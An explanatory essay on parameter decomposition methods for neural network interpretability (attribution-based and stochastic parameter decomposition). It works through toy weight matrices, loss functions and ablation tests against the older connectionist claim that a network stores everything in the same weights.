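# Parameter decomposition: testing whether a neural network's weights contain separable mechanisms

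## The claim that a network stores everything in the same weights

Parameter decomposition methods try to write a trained neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as a sum of simpler pieces, only a few of which matter for any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first of these methods, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a later one to a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The researchers hope that the pieces are the network's mechanisms, meaning parts of the weights that each do one job and that the network needs only on some inputs.

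Bushnaq and colleagues explicitly assume that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input, or at least not to the same degree. If this were false, they add, nobody could split a network into separable functional units. Connectionists, an older school of cognitive scientists who model the mind as a network of simple units, denied something very close to this assumption. They held that a network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, with each weight serving many items. On the strongest version of this idea, called superposed storage, a network has no separate parts to find.

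### Weights, activations and ablation

A neural network consists of units joined by connections. Each unit has a number, its activation, which changes from input to input. Each connection also has a number, its weight, which stays fixed once training ends. The computer calculates a unit's activation by multiplying the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight on the connection between them, adding up the products and usually applying a nonlinear function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Many networks also add a constant for each unit, its bias. Input units receive the problem and output units give the answer. Hidden units lie in between, and the training examples do not specify what their activations should represent.

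A weight matrix is a table of all the weights between two groups of units, with one row for each receiving unit and one column for each sending unit. In the simplest kind, a rank-one matrix, the entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in a list u times the j-th number in a list v. Multiplying the incoming activations by this matrix produces the pattern u, scaled by how well the activations match the pattern v. Every weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, usually in infinitely many ways. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* instead joins all the weights of a network into one long list, a vector. A "part" of the network can then be another list of the same length, with an entry for every weight, so it need not be confined to one group of connections.

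Ablation means removing part of a network, wholly or partially, to see whether the output changes. If the output for some input stays the same, the network did not need that part for that input. Connectionists ran such experiments on hidden units well before anyone tried them on pieces of weight matrices. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations* describes one by Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), who trained a network on a logic problem and then removed its sixteen hidden units one at a time. Removing units with more local functions caused more severe and more specific damage. So not all networks of this type store everything everywhere, and the extent to which a given network does so has to be measured.

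### Two memories in one matrix

The best-known statement of the connectionist view is the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing* (PDP, 1986). Its opening chapter, *The Appeal of PDP*, contrasts two accounts of memory. In most models of the time, a memory was a static copy of a pattern, and remembering meant finding the copy and moving it into a working store. A PDP network instead stores only connection strengths that allow it to re-create the pattern when given the right cue.

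The chapter's example has four "A" units that represent an object's look and four "B" units that represent its smell. Each A unit connects to each B unit, which makes sixteen connections. A rose has the look (+1, −1, −1, +1) and the smell (−1, −1, +1, +1). A steak has the look (−1, +1, −1, +1) and the smell (−1, +1, +1, −1). The network stores one object by setting each weight to 0.25 times the product of the activations of the two units it connects, which is a simple form of the Hebb learning rule. The result is a rank-one matrix. Adding the rose and steak matrices together stores both objects.

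| Weights into | Rose only | Steak only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B unit 1 | −.25, +.25, +.25, −.25 | +.25, −.25, +.25, −.25 | 0, 0, +.5, −.5 |
| B unit 2 | −.25, +.25, +.25, −.25 | −.25, +.25, −.25, +.25 | −.5, +.5, 0, 0 |
| B unit 3 | +.25, −.25, −.25, +.25 | −.25, +.25, −.25, +.25 | 0, 0, −.5, +.5 |
| B unit 4 | +.25, −.25, −.25, +.25 | +.25, −.25, +.25, −.25 | +.5, −.5, 0, 0 |

When the combined network receives the look of the rose, the first B unit gets (+.5 × −1) + (−.5 × +1) = −1, which is correct. The other three units also come out right, and so does the smell of the steak. Eight weights have cancelled to zero, and each of the other eight contributes equally to both memories, so no single weight belongs to the rose. But if we subtract the steak matrix from the combined one, the network still produces the smell of the rose from its look, while the look of the steak now produces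 nothing. Two memories can therefore share every nonzero weight and still be separable, as long as a "part" may be a matrix that overlaps with other matrices.

This works cleanly because the two looks are uncorrelated, meaning that the products of their matching entries sum to zero. The simple Hebb rule stores a set of patterns perfectly only under that condition. Better learning rules can store correlated patterns, but similar patterns then affect one another. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), the third chapter of the same work, describes this as a benefit. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, its estimate that gorillas like onions also rises, because similar activation patterns pass through the same altered weights. Completely separate storage would prevent interference but also remove this kind of generalization.

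The combined matrix is also the sum of a matrix holding only its first and third rows and a matrix holding only its second and fourth. Both of these have rank one, but both are active for the rose and the steak, so neither corresponds to a memory. The split by memory can be identified only from the inputs, because nothing in the arithmetic of the matrix singles it out. Under that split alone, one piece is enough for each object. Decomposition methods use the same criterion, preferring pieces that few inputs need.

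Hinton and colleagues wrote that under superposed storage every weight takes part in storing many items, which means that nobody can single out one location in the network as the memory of a given item. They applied this claim to individual modules, not to whole brains or networks, and expected mental images and sentence structures to be stored in different modules.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder tried to define this mixing precisely. His dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), argued that the essence of distributed representation is superposition, meaning many contents represented over the same space. Under his 1991 definition, which LibreTexts quotes, two items are superposed if the same resources represent both, and one of his examples is "multiple different associations encoded in one set of weights". He allowed that superposition comes in degrees, since some resources may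 not serve every content, and that how superposed two items are depends on how one defines and measures resources. The memories of the rose and the steak, for example, are completely superposed if the resources are single weights, but not superposed at all if the resources are rank-one matrices.

Interpretability researchers now mostly use "superposition" to mean that a layer represents more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions in its activations. Olah (2023), in a note also titled *Distributed Representations*, relates this usage to the older idea. Superposed storage concerns the weights, and it can occur even when activation directions don't overlap. The rose and the steak, for example, are stored in the same weights although the activation patterns for their looks are at right angles.

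### The network that judged sixteen propositions

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) used superposed storage to argue that beliefs might not exist. They observed that common sense treats beliefs as separate states, each with a meaning, that can have an effect on one occasion and none on another. They called this picture propositional modularity. In their example, Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. When the butler says that he spent the evening at the hotel and came back on the morning train, Clouseau infers that he is lying. Common sense holds that there is a fact about whether Clouseau used the first belief, the second, or both.

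Their Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 68 weights and five biases. Each input was a string of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for an animal and eight for a property, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. The training set held ten true propositions, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have fins". Back propagation, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce errors, was run until the output was consistently above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers to two propositions outside the training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales". Network B was trained the same way on the same sixteen propositions plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs".

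The argument then runs as follows.

1. On the common-sense view, a belief is a discrete state that can be active in one piece of thinking and inert in another.
2. When Network A answers any question, many weights, many biases and many hidden units take part.
3. Each weight, bias and hidden unit helps to encode information about many propositions.
4. So no distinct part of the network represents any one proposition.
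5. To ask whether the stored proposition "Dogs have fur" played a role in some answer, there has to be a state to ask about. There is none, so the question makes no sense, and no proposition has a causal role of its own.
6. Nothing in such a network can therefore be a belief, and if human memory works this way, beliefs go the way of phlogiston.

Network B illustrates step 4. In a traditional model, where each proposition has its own node, anyone could point to what the extra proposition added. Ramsey and colleagues found that their two networks differed in many, widespread ways that had no systematic relation to the added proposition. They also argued against two ways of identifying a belief with something in the network. A belief cannot be the pattern of hidden activations that a proposition evokes, because people keep their beliefs while not using them and a network has only one activation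 pattern at a time. Nor can it be the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern, because that disposition cannot be separated from the dispositions to produce other patterns.

Ramsey and colleagues made their conclusion conditional, taking no position on whether such networks are good models of human memory. Whether trained weights have parts doesn't depend on the psychology, so only the inference from step 3 to step 4 matters here. That inference is logically invalid, because the rose and steak matrix satisfies step 3 (for its working weights) but violates step 4. Ramsey and colleagues knew about this gap. They discuss a computer running a word processor, where the pieces of a sentence may be scattered across memory. Casual inspection wouldn't find them, but someone who understood the system could still erase that sentence and no other. They conceded that a network might have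 a similar hidden encoding, and that if anyone discovered one, "our argument would be seriously undermined". But they placed the burden of proof on critics, who in 1990 could offer little more than the possibility. Philosophers have since disputed the argument on other grounds.

In the input codes that they printed, the ninth and tenth input units are off in all sixteen original propositions and on only in "Fish have eggs". A weight leading out of a unit whose activation is zero contributes nothing to the output, and ordinary back propagation leaves it unchanged. So the eight weights leading out of these two units do nothing for the sixteen propositions in Network A, and in Network B training changes them only in response to the added proposition. Setting all eight to zero in Network B would leave its other sixteen answers unchanged. The answer to "Fish have eggs" might also stay the same,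 since the shared weights could produce most of it. Step 3 is therefore false of some weights in the networks meant to illustrate it. This does not refute the general argument, because the input code was made by hand and a different code would remove the problem.

### Three claims in one

"Everything is in the same weights" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

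The mildest version of the claim is that items share individual weights. This is true of the rose and steak matrix and of most of Network A. It is also compatible with decomposition methods, which let components overlap on any weight. Allowing this would be pointless if each mechanism had its own separate weights.

A much stronger claim is that the weights are inseparable, meaning that removing any part of them, however one draws its boundaries, harms everything the network does. Ramsey and colleagues need something like this for step 4. Researchers can test it by ablation, removing a proposed component and checking whether the output stays the same on most inputs and changes on the few where the component should matter. Removing only one component can give a misleading result, because the network may not need that component until others are missing too.

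The remaining claim is that no part of the weights has its own content. This could be true even of a network whose weights divide easily into removable parts, if each part mattered for unrelated inputs. Testing it means looking at the inputs for which the network needs a given component, asking whether a person can describe what they have in common, and checking whether changes to the component have predictable effects. The 1990 argument, however, is about propositions, such as "Dogs have fur". A network could have a separable part for a general skill, such as forming plurals, and still keep its facts thoroughly mixed. Finding that part would count against the broad claim about content, but it would not show that the network stores individual facts separately.

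If a network's weights can be separated into components, the result could resemble either of two quite different kinds of system described in older work on complexity. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described nearly decomposable systems, whose subsystems interact strongly inside themselves and only weakly with one another. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms divided into poorly insulated cubicles. Each room reaches its own temperature within hours, almost independently of the others, and the rooms take days to even out, so in the meantime one thermometer per room is enough. Bechtel and Richardson (1993), in *Discovering Complexity*, a study of how life scientists explain systems by assigning tasks to their parts, used the term "integrated system" for a harder case, in which the parts have specific tasks but influence one another heavily through feedback.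 Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, argues that such a system still has distinct parts. His example is the macaque visual system, which has 32 regions and about a third of all the possible connections between them, yet processes color, shape and movement in different regions. A researcher could study the components of a nearly decomposable network one at a time. In an integrated network, each component would still have a specific task, but its contribution would depend on which others were active, so a list of components would explain much less. Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, says that most biological systems have proved nearly decomposable enough to study, but leaves open whether human beings could understand one that was not.

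## The first method: splitting weights by attribution

A weight matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns two incoming activations into two outgoing ones. It is the sum of two rank-one matrices, which we can call the sum part and the difference part. The sum part has 1.5 in every position, so it sends 1.5 times the sum of the inputs to each output. The difference part has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) and responds only to the difference between the inputs.

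On the input (1, 1), the whole matrix produces (3, 3). The sum part alone also produces (3, 3), and the difference part produces (0, 0). On (1, −1), the whole matrix produces (1, −1), all of which comes from the difference part. A network that receives only these two inputs needs only one part for each. But a single weight can be needed for both inputs. For example, setting the top right weight to zero changes the output for (1, 1) to (2, 3) and the output for (1, −1) to (2, −1).

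Unlike the rose and steak matrix, which somebody made by adding two memories together, this matrix was not built from a sum part and a difference part. That split works because of the inputs, and a different split is better for other inputs. Suppose the same matrix receives only (1, 0) and (0, 1). On (1, 0), the sum part produces (1.5, 1.5) and the difference part (0.5, −0.5), and the network needs both to reach the right answer, (2, 1). Splitting the matrix by columns is better, with one piece having rows (2, 0) and (1, 0) and the other having rows (0, 1) and (0, 2), because each input then needs only one piece.

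If the inputs are spread over the whole plane, no split into two parts is useful. Removing a part leaves the output unchanged only when that part maps the input to zero, and a nonzero two-by-two matrix can do this only for inputs on a single line through the origin. So all inputs need both parts, except those on at most two lines.

The matrix contains the same four numbers in all three cases. Singular value decomposition, the standard way of splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces, gives the sum part and the difference part every time because it ignores the inputs. Whether weights have separable parts depends on both the network and the inputs it receives.

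In *41*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked Lee Sharkey, who helped develop the first decomposition method, whether it would count a car's steering wheel and speedometer as one part, since both work whenever the car is moving. Sharkey answered that it depends on which function of the car one wants to explain. The method would separate the engine from the brakes because, for most of a drive, someone could remove the brakes and nothing would change. Filan concluded that too narrow a range of inputs could merge mechanisms that a wider range would separate, and Sharkey agreed. Sharkey also accepted that small networks that have learned modular addition or group multiplication may use all their weights on every input, in which case the method would return the original network in one piece. That result would be ambiguous, since the weights may be inseparable or the inputs may be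 too uniform to separate them.

### Three conditions

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits the weights of a network, called the target model, into parts called parameter components. The components should meet three conditions. Parameter faithfulness means that they add up to the target model's weights. Minimality means that as few of them as possible are needed to reproduce the target model's output on any one input. Simplicity means that each uses as little computational machinery as possible.

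Dropping any of these requirements allows decompositions that explain nothing. Without parameter faithfulness, the components could be small networks that reproduce the target network's behavior in a different way, since quite different weights can produce the same outputs.

Without minimality, a description that treats each hidden neuron separately would meet the requirements. The weights into one neuron form a rank-one matrix, which is as simple as a nonzero matrix can be, and these matrices add up to the full weight matrix. In the two-by-two example, the pieces are the top row and the bottom row, and the input (1, 1) needs both. The APD researchers argue that such a description is accurate but needlessly long, and that each piece has several unrelated jobs. In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged work arguing that neuron-by-neuron descriptions are less wasteful than researchers had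 thought, so it is not settled how wasteful they are.

Without the simplicity requirement, a single component containing the entire network would meet the others, because its weights would equal the target's and every input would need only that one component.

Filan raised a subtler case, in which each layer of the network is one component. Sharkey replied that this would be the best split if every unit were active on every input, because each layer would then apply one fixed linear map. But the whole network would then apply one fixed linear map too, and a single layer would be enough. If instead half of a three-layer network serves one kind of input and half serves another, the network can be split into six components, two per layer, with each component serving one kind of input. Each input then needs only three components. If the components don't match the two kinds of input, every input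 needs all six.

### How APD trains the components

APD turns the conditions into three losses, quantities that gradient descent reduces. The target model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts C components. Each component has one number for every weight in the target model and starts from random values.

The loss for parameter faithfulness is the simplest. If θ_w is weight number w of the target model and P_cw is the corresponding entry of component c, it is

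faithfulness loss = Σ_w (θ_w − Σ_c P_cw)²

The other two losses depend on which components matter for a given input x, and APD estimates this first. It runs the target model on x, which is the forward pass, and then works backward through the network to compute gradients, which measure how much each output would change for a small change in each weight. The attribution of component c is

A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) Σ_o ( Σ_w (∂f_o/∂θ_w) P_cw )² ]

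where f_o is output number o and d is the number of outputs. The inner sum multiplies each gradient by the component's entry for that weight, and the total estimates how much output o would change if somebody removed the component. Squaring, averaging over outputs and taking the square root gives a single number per component. For the two-by-two matrix the estimate is exact, because the output is a linear function of the weights. On (1, 1), the sum part has an attribution of 3 and the difference part 0. On (1, 0), the sum part has 1.5 and the difference part 0.5.

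APD then keeps only the components with the largest attributions. Some inputs need more components than others, so the researchers used batch top-k selection, which lets the number vary by input. They chose an average number k per input, multiplied it by the number of inputs in the batch, and kept that many of the largest attributions across the whole batch. In one experiment with 2,048 inputs per batch, 130 components and k = 1.28, APD kept 2,621 of the 266,240 attributions.

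For each input, the selected components add up to a new set of weights, κ(x) = Σ_c s_c(x) P_c, where s_c(x) is 1 if APD selected component c for that input and 0 otherwise. APD runs the network again with these weights and compares the results:

minimality loss = D( f(x, θ), f(x, κ(x)) )

Here D is a distance measure, such as mean squared error or, for probabilities, KL divergence. Despite its name, this loss measures how well a few components reproduce the target's output. Only the limit k keeps the number of components small.

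Gradient descent then adjusts the selected components to reproduce the output better, which should raise their attributions on similar inputs, so that APD selects them again. Sharkey gave an example of how this can produce specialized components. Two components may each have half learned to handle the same feature of the input, and one will have a slightly larger attribution by chance. Whenever APD selects only that one, gradient descent updates only that one, and its lead grows.

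Filan asked why the method limits the number of components used on each input and not the total number. One input could use components 1, 3 and 5 and another could use 2, 4 and 6, even if the network did the same work on both. Parameter faithfulness discourages this, because two full copies of a mechanism add up to twice the target model's weights for that mechanism. But a spare component could cancel the surplus. Partly for this reason, the APD researchers also stated a stricter condition, that removing inactive components partially and in any combination should not change the output. APD does not check this condition directly.

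In some experiments the researchers added a loss that compares the activations produced by the selected components with those inside the original network, because the components might otherwise produce the right output by a different computation. They did not apply this loss everywhere, because theories of how networks pack in many computations predict that unused components add noise to the activations, which later nonlinear steps filter out. The selected components should not have to reproduce that noise. The researchers described how to balance these two concerns as an open problem.

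### Measuring simplicity

Ideally, the simplicity loss would add up the ranks of all the matrices in the active components. Rank jumps between whole numbers, though, and so gives gradient descent no slope to follow, and a little noise gives almost any matrix full rank. APD uses singular values instead. These are the sizes of the rank-one pieces that singular value decomposition produces, and a matrix's rank is the number of them that are not zero. If λ_clm is singular value m of component c in layer l, then

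simplicity loss = Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l Σ_m |λ_clm|^p

with p no greater than 1. The inner sum over singular values is a power of what mathematicians call the Schatten norm. The singular values of the two-by-two matrix are 3 and 1, so the sum is 4 when p = 1 and about 2.73 when p = 0.5, and it approaches 2, the rank, as p approaches zero. The researchers mostly used p = 0.9 or p = 1. To avoid a singular value decomposition at every training step, they stored each matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices and penalized the sizes of those.

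With p = 1, the two-by-two example gives these penalties, counting the parts that each input needs:

| Input | Sum and difference parts | Column parts | Matrix left whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 4.47 | 4 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 4.47 | 4 |
| (1, 0) | 4 | 2.24 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 2.24 | 4 |
| Almost any other | 4 | 4.47 | 4 |

If the network receives only (1, 1) and (1, −1), splitting the matrix into its sum and difference parts gives the lowest loss, and if it receives only (1, 0) and (0, 1), splitting it into columns does. For inputs all over the plane, leaving the matrix whole gives a loss no higher than the best split and uses one component instead of two. These results match the earlier arithmetic.

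The total loss is the faithfulness loss plus β times the minimality loss plus α times the simplicity loss. The conditions can conflict, so the result is a compromise that depends on the α and β the researchers choose.

### The shortest description

The conditions come from the minimum description length principle, according to which the best account of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. Here the account has to record, for each input, which components acted and how strongly. Naming one of C components takes log₂C bits. If α is the number of bits needed to record one strength, a component of rank r takes α × r more. The ideal loss is therefore

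description length of x = Σ_c [ log₂C + α × Σ_l rank(P_cl) ], summing over active components

The first term favors few active components, which is minimality, and the second favors components of low rank, which is simplicity.

Suppose there are 1,024 components, so naming one takes 10 bits, and α is 8. Describing two rank-one components that act together takes 36 bits if they are separate and 26 bits if they are merged into one component of rank two. When only one of them acts, the separate description takes 18 bits and the merged one still takes 26. Merging therefore shortens the average description if the two act together on more than 8/18, or about 44 percent, of the inputs that need either of them. When α is zero, merging always shortens the description, so the shortest one is the undivided network. As α grows, merging helps only for components that nearly always act together.

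So the number and size of the parts depend on a setting as well as on the network. Filan asked whether the method assumes there is a true decomposition that it approaches, and Sharkey had not decided. If someone built a toy network to a plan, another person could describe it equivalently using more parts, or more complicated ones. The builder might well think that description worse, but it would be hard to call it false. Sharkey thought that for natural networks, too, the decomposition might just be the shortest and simplest explanation available.

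This weakens what a successful decomposition could show about superposed storage, but the result is not arbitrary, because no choice of α makes the sum part removable on the input (1, 0). The method also has a more general limitation. As Bushnaq and colleagues pointed out in 2026, a short description of the weights used on an input is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation, and nobody has a principled general measure of how simple a component is.

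### Why weights and not activations

Most earlier attempts to split networks into parts worked on activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. A transcoder is similar but learns to predict a layer's output from its input. Goodfire, a company where several of the same researchers have since worked, compared activations to a model's thoughts and argued that reading them doesn't immediately explain the computations behind them.

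One objection to transcoders concerns layers that apply a single linear map, such as a rotation, to every input. A transcoder with more directions can always imitate this map in more specialized pieces, so the number of "features" that researchers find depends on how many they allow, a problem called feature splitting. The pieces of a parameter decomposition have to add up to the actual weights, so the APD researchers argued that extra pieces would gain nothing and that the ideal result is a single component for the whole map. Sharkey made a related point about the days of the week, which some networks represent as points around a circle. Seven separate directions can describe the days, but a two-dimensional component would be a shorter and more natural description of a step that rotates the circle.

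A vector with an entry for every weight can also describe a mechanism that involves many neurons, several attention heads (the units that move information between words in a language model) or several layers. The same procedure applies in principle to any type of network. The whole network is itself such a vector, and so is the zero vector, which does nothing. Training moves the network through the space of these vectors.

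*Interpretability in Parameter Space* illustrates the idea with a hypothetical network that has learned that the sky is blue and stores this fact using neurons scattered over several layers. The researchers argued that a single vector in the space of weights would implement this knowledge. Changing the weights along that vector would change the output on inputs that use the fact, and removing the vector would have no effect on other inputs. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that this kind of hidden encoding would undermine their argument about beliefs. However, the APD experiments did not include any network that had learned facts of this sort.

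The method assumes that mechanisms combine by addition in the weights, which the researchers call parameter linearity. Constructions in which many computations share the same weights approximately satisfy this assumption, as did the toy networks in the APD experiments. The researchers regarded it as an empirical question whether other networks do.

### What limits APD

APD recovered most of the expected parts of a few toy networks, with small errors, but its developers never considered it ready for anything larger. Five months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) proposed a replacement and listed three problems with APD: its attributions, its sensitivity to settings and its memory use.

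Gradient attributions are first-order estimates, so they are reliable for small changes, but removing a component is often a large change. An attention head uses the softmax function to turn scores for earlier words into shares that add up to one, and it takes information from each word in proportion to its share. Suppose there are two words, and one component gives the first a score of 10 while the second scores 0. The first word's share is 0.99995. A small change in its score hardly affects this share, so the gradient is only about 0.000045, and the estimated effect of removing the component is ten times that, or 0.00045. Removing the component would actually cut the share to 0.5, a drop about 1,100 times larger than the estimate. APD could therefore discard a component that the input needs.

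Sharkey told Filan that the group was keen to replace gradients. The researchers had a great deal of trouble splitting a network they had wired by hand, which should have been easy, and Sharkey blamed the gradients. The attribution formula also requires one backward pass for every output, which takes little compute for a toy network with a hundred outputs. But the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in 2026 has 50,277 outputs, one for each token (word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, so APD could not run on it without some approximation.

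The settings are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use APD as evidence. The learning rate and batch size made little difference, but the weights given to the losses mattered a great deal, and k mattered somewhat less. The simplicity loss had a weight of 0.7 for a toy network with five inputs and 20 for a network of the same design with forty. The number of parts that an input should use does not simply determine k either. In three of the toy experiments, an average of 0.25, 2 and 1 input features were active at a time, and each active feature should have required about one component, but the values of k were 0.211, 1 and 1.28 respectively.

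Sharkey explained that the group searched for values of k that gave the right answer, which they knew because they had designed the networks' tasks. The experiments therefore show that APD can find the right parts with some settings, but they give little evidence about whether a researcher could recognize those settings without already knowing the parts. The same problem applies to any network whose mechanisms are unknown, including every network that could provide evidence about the connectionist claim.

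A wrong k also makes APD split functions or merge them. The value 1.28 came from a network that had learned a hundred simple functions, one for each input feature. At that value, APD often had to activate more components than there were active features, so it spread some functions over several components. With k = 1, it spread fewer functions, but more components took on two functions each. Apollo Research, where the group developed APD, acknowledged in its announcement that the method had required a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together, and it suspected that top-k selection was the cause. In 2025 Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that a poor choice of k had even led APD to cut a matrix that works as a unit into about a hundred parts. Forcing every matrix in a component to have rank one removed most of these errors in a two-layer network, but it also rules out components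 of higher rank within a layer, and allowing such components was one of the reasons for working with weights.

The method needs a lot of memory because every component is as long as the list of weights under study, so 130 components take 130 times the memory of those weights. Larger networks presumably have more mechanisms as well as more weights, so in the worst case memory use grows with the square of the network's size. The developers argued that this was less of a problem than it looked, because components could be limited to low rank or to a few layers, and because training a sparse autoencoder for every layer might be even more demanding.

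APD is also biased toward mechanisms that sit in a single layer, although its developers wanted it not to depend on how a network arranges its computations. The simplicity loss penalizes a component's total rank, summed over the weight matrices it uses. A mechanism that uses one rank-one matrix has a total rank of 1, while an equivalent mechanism spread over two layers has a total rank of at least 2 and is penalized more. APD can still find components that span layers, but it may struggle more to do so. The developers hoped that a better measure of simplicity would remove this bias, but had only a speculative candidate. Confining each component to one matrix would greatly reduce memory use, but it would work against their goal, because someone would then have to work out which components belong together.

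## Later methods: testing components with random and worst-case ablations

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues proposed in 2025, confines every piece to one weight matrix. The pieces are rank-one matrices called subcomponents, each the product of an output pattern u and an input pattern v. SPD splits each weight matrix W of the target model into C of them:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

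C can be larger than the rank of the matrix, so a small matrix can still contain many separate mechanisms.

Using rank-one pieces saves a great deal of memory. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has about 2.4 million weights, but a rank-one piece of it takes only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers to store. In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues split the 28 million weights of a small language model into 38,912 subcomponents, which take about 121 million numbers in total. The same number of APD components, each as long as the full list of weights, would take about 1.1 trillion. The drawback is that a mechanism that spans two matrices, or has a rank above one, comes out in several pieces that someone has to group afterwards.

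### Predicting which pieces matter

APD estimated each component's influence from gradients and kept the top k. SPD gives each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. A g of 0 means that removing all or part of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged, and a g of 1 means that the network needs all of it. Measuring g directly would require trying a huge number of ablations on every input, so SPD trains a causal importance function to predict g while it trains the subcomponents.

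In the 2025 toy experiments, this function was a set of tiny networks, one per subcomponent, each of which received a single number measuring how well the incoming activations matched the subcomponent's input pattern v. Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that one number would be too little information in larger models, because whether a subcomponent matters can depend on what later layers do with its output. For the language model, they switched to one shared transformer that receives the activations entering all 24 decomposed matrices at once. By the dimensions they list, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the whole language model.

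A predictor that large could in principle learn to do the target model's work itself by switching pieces on and off. SPD limits this by having the predictor set only a lower bound on how strongly each subcomponent acts, while a random number determines the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore argued that the predictor can be arbitrarily complex. In a sparse autoencoder, by contrast, a very flexible encoder raises doubts about whether the network really represents the features the encoder finds. The argument for SPD holds only for the ablations that training covers, since a predictor can still exploit patterns that don't come up in training.

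### One mask with numbers

On each input, SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a mask m:

m = g + (1 − g) × r

The source r is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The mask is always 1 when g is 1, but when g is 0 the mask can be anything from 0 (component removed) to 1 (component untouched).

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) again illustrates this. Its sum part has 1.5 in every position, and its difference part has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). On the input (1, 1), suppose the sum part has g = 1, the difference part has g = 0, and the draw for the difference part is r = 0.3. The difference part then gets a mask of 0.3, and the masked matrix has rows (1.65, 1.35) and (1.35, 1.65). It still produces (3, 3), as it would for any other r, so g = 0 was correct.

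On the input (1, 0), the same masks produce (1.65, 1.35) instead of (2, 1), so g = 0 is wrong for this input. With g = 0.8 and the same draw, the mask is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 and the output is (1.93, 1.07), which is much closer to (2, 1).

The stochastic reconstruction loss measures such errors. For S random draws it is

stochastic reconstruction loss = (1/S) Σ_s D( f(x, W′(r_s)), f(x, W) )

where W′(r_s) is the set of masked weights and D is again a distance between outputs. One draw per training step turned out to be enough.

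If this were the only loss, the predictor could minimize it by giving every subcomponent an importance of 1. SPD therefore adds an importance minimality loss, the sum of g^p over all subcomponents, which pushes every g toward zero. Suppose we hold the sum and difference parts fixed, set p = 1, measure errors by mean squared error and give the importance loss a weight of 0.01. On (1, 0), the average error caused by masking the difference part is (1 − g)²/12, and the total loss is lowest at g = 0.94. On (1, 1), masking that part causes no error, so its g falls to 0. SPD therefore doesn't require setting the number of parts for each input in advance.

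An importance of 0.94 allows a cut of up to 6 percent but doesn't require one, so the penalty doesn't shrink the subcomponents themselves. APD's simplicity loss did shrink its components, which then no longer added up to the target's weights. SPD drops that loss because its subcomponents are rank-one matrices, which already have the lowest possible rank. It keeps APD's parameter faithfulness loss.

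Random masks also help training. Under top-k selection, a component that APD wrongly left out received no gradient, so training could not correct the error. Under SPD, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) also points out, a subcomponent with zero importance is still partly switched on most of the time, so it can still receive a gradient. That paper adapted SPD to language-model architectures. It found the random loss noisy and added a version without random draws to help training converge. Bushnaq and colleagues dealt with the noise by also masking one matrix at a time and leaving the others whole. That takes an extra run of the network for every matrix, so in 2026 they masked a random subset of the matrices on each run instead.

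In 2025, SPD also split a matrix that works as a unit into too many pieces when the coefficient on the importance loss was too high. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced this to a mathematical mistake. They had let importances, and therefore masks, fall slightly below zero to keep gradients flowing. Keeping the masks at zero or above removed most of the splitting.

### Why any combination of removals should work

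Any network can pass the simpler test of removing all the unimportant components at once and comparing the outputs.

Suppose the same matrix receives the four inputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). As before, (1, 0) needs only the first column, (0, 1) only the second, (1, 1) only the sum part and (1, −1) only the difference part. These four pieces add up to twice the original matrix, so we add a fifth piece, equal to minus the original matrix, to correct the total. If we declare the fifth piece unimportant on every input, the decomposition meets all three of APD's conditions, because the pieces add up to the target's weights, each input needs only one piece, and that piece has rank one.

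Bushnaq and colleagues describe the general form of this trick. Each data point x gets its own low-rank component θ_x, chosen to give the target model's output on x, with an importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other data point. One more component equals the target's weights minus all the others and has an importance of 0 on every data point. Reconstruction is perfect on the training data, but the result is a lookup table. It can be built without looking inside the target model, and it would fail on new data.

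This matters for the connectionist claim because even a network with completely inseparable weights would have a decomposition that passes the simpler test. Passing that test is therefore no evidence of separate parts.

Random masks expose the trick because the made-up pieces change the output on inputs that supposedly don't use them. On (1, 0), only the first column should matter, and the output should be (2, 1). But if the fifth piece gets a mask of 0.5 and the others are removed, the output is (1, 0.5). If the sum part is left in place instead, the output is (3.5, 2.5).

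The same problem arises on a smaller scale when two components cancel each other. Suppose that, on some input, component A adds 1 to an output and component B subtracts 1. Removing both changes nothing, so the simpler test could label both as unimportant. Removing only A shifts the output by 1, and masks of 0.9 and 0.2 shift it by 0.7, so both components are important on that input under the stricter rule. The stricter rule also closes the loophole left open by Filan's question about duplicate components, where a spare component could cancel a surplus copy of a mechanism.

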